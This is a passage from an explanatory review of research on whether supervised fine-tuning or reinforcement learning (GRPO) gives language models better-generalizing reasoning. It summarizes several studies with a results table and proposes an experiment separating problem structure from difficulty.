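The 16-point gap on MATH500 is partly due to a weak comparison. Kordi and colleagues also found that training on MATH's own solutions lowers models' scores, and the theorem entries include conditions and counterexamples that such solutions often leave out. Training on long solutions that explain when each theorem applies would be a fairer comparison. Peng and colleagues report their main results on unaltered tests, so it is unclear whether the trained models check a theorem's conditions more reliably when someone changes them.

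### The same problems with SFT and RLVR

The claim that the training method matters most takes its name from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In the paper's card game and navigation task, models trained with reinforcement learning coped with changed rules, while models trained with SFT did not. The reinforcement learning models still needed some SFT first so that they would answer in a consistent format.

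In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with mathematics. They trained copies of the same base models on 47,000 problems, some with GRPO and others with SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests and two sets of multiple-choice questions, SciQ (science) and CommonsenseQA.

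| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 13.3 | 78.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 77.0 | 26.7 | 89.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 10.0 | 86.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 13.3 | 79.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 71.4 | 20.0 | 90.7 | 76.1 |

The largest differences are outside mathematics, where SFT sometimes did serious damage. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost equally well with either method.

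The two copies were given the same problems but trained differently. SFT used one teacher solution per problem and a learning rate 50 times as high as GRPO's, while GRPO used eight of the model's own attempts per problem. GRPO also effectively skips problems on which the attempts all succeed or all fail, while SFT learns from every problem that comes with a solution. The two copies therefore learned from different mixes of difficulty, even though neither this study nor *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* was designed to vary difficulty.

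Shi and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. SFT gave the models many features that the base models lacked, whereas GRPO mostly kept the existing ones. On questions that only the GRPO-trained model answered correctly, the researchers found a small set of features that were more active in that model than in the base model. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected their answers to between 12.5% and 55.6% of the questions. But the base models had answered all of these questions incorrectly, so changing an answer could only raise the score. On a four-option question, switching at random to another option would be right a third of the time. Amplifying an equal number of random features would show how much of the gain comes from chance.

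Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning is inherently better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some influential comparisons trained the SFT models only briefly or without long chains of thought. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is suitable.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the number of training solutions matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its performance on twelve other reasoning tasks. With one correct solution per problem, SFT did worse than GRPO on those tasks. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced, SFT did nearly as well. It matched GRPO when 98,000 incorrect attempts were added to equal GRPO's total number of attempts.

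The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and the trained models used those methods more often on new tasks. Varied solution methods may therefore help in the same way as varied problems. The best result, which beat GRPO's, came from a set that took 90% of its solutions from the GRPO-trained model. This shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has produced, but not that SFT could have produced it alone.

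Hou and colleagues also found that restricting SFT to the roughly 10,000 problems the model had solved during reinforcement learning improved its general reasoning and left its mathematics about the same. The excluded problems were probably harder for the model, so the result fits the idea that GRPO benefits from skipping hard problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes similar filtering of SFT data to narrow the generalization gap between SFT and RL in models that process images and text.

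### When harder problems would help

Most of these experiments didn't deliberately vary difficulty, so they can't show that it is unimportant. The large gap Pei and colleagues found between difficult and simple problems still needs an explanation. The results do suggest that harder problems should teach a more general method when they make a narrow method fail more often than a general one.

Training a model to average long lists of large numbers, for example, would reward it for using the add-and-divide template and give it practice in adding. Problems that give the average and ask for a missing number take much easier arithmetic, but the template gives the wrong answer on them.

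Difficulty still determines whether the model can learn from the missing-number problem. A model that always uses the template would never get a reward on that problem, so it would need a worked solution or an easier problem of the same kind.

A developer could test whether structure matters more than difficulty by training a separate model on each of four sets: easy and hard problems that a template can solve, and easy and hard problems that it can't. If structure matters more, the models trained on problems that a template can't solve should be more accurate on altered problems than the other two. If difficulty has a separate effect, the model trained on hard problems that a template can solve should also be more accurate than the one trained on easy problems of that kind.
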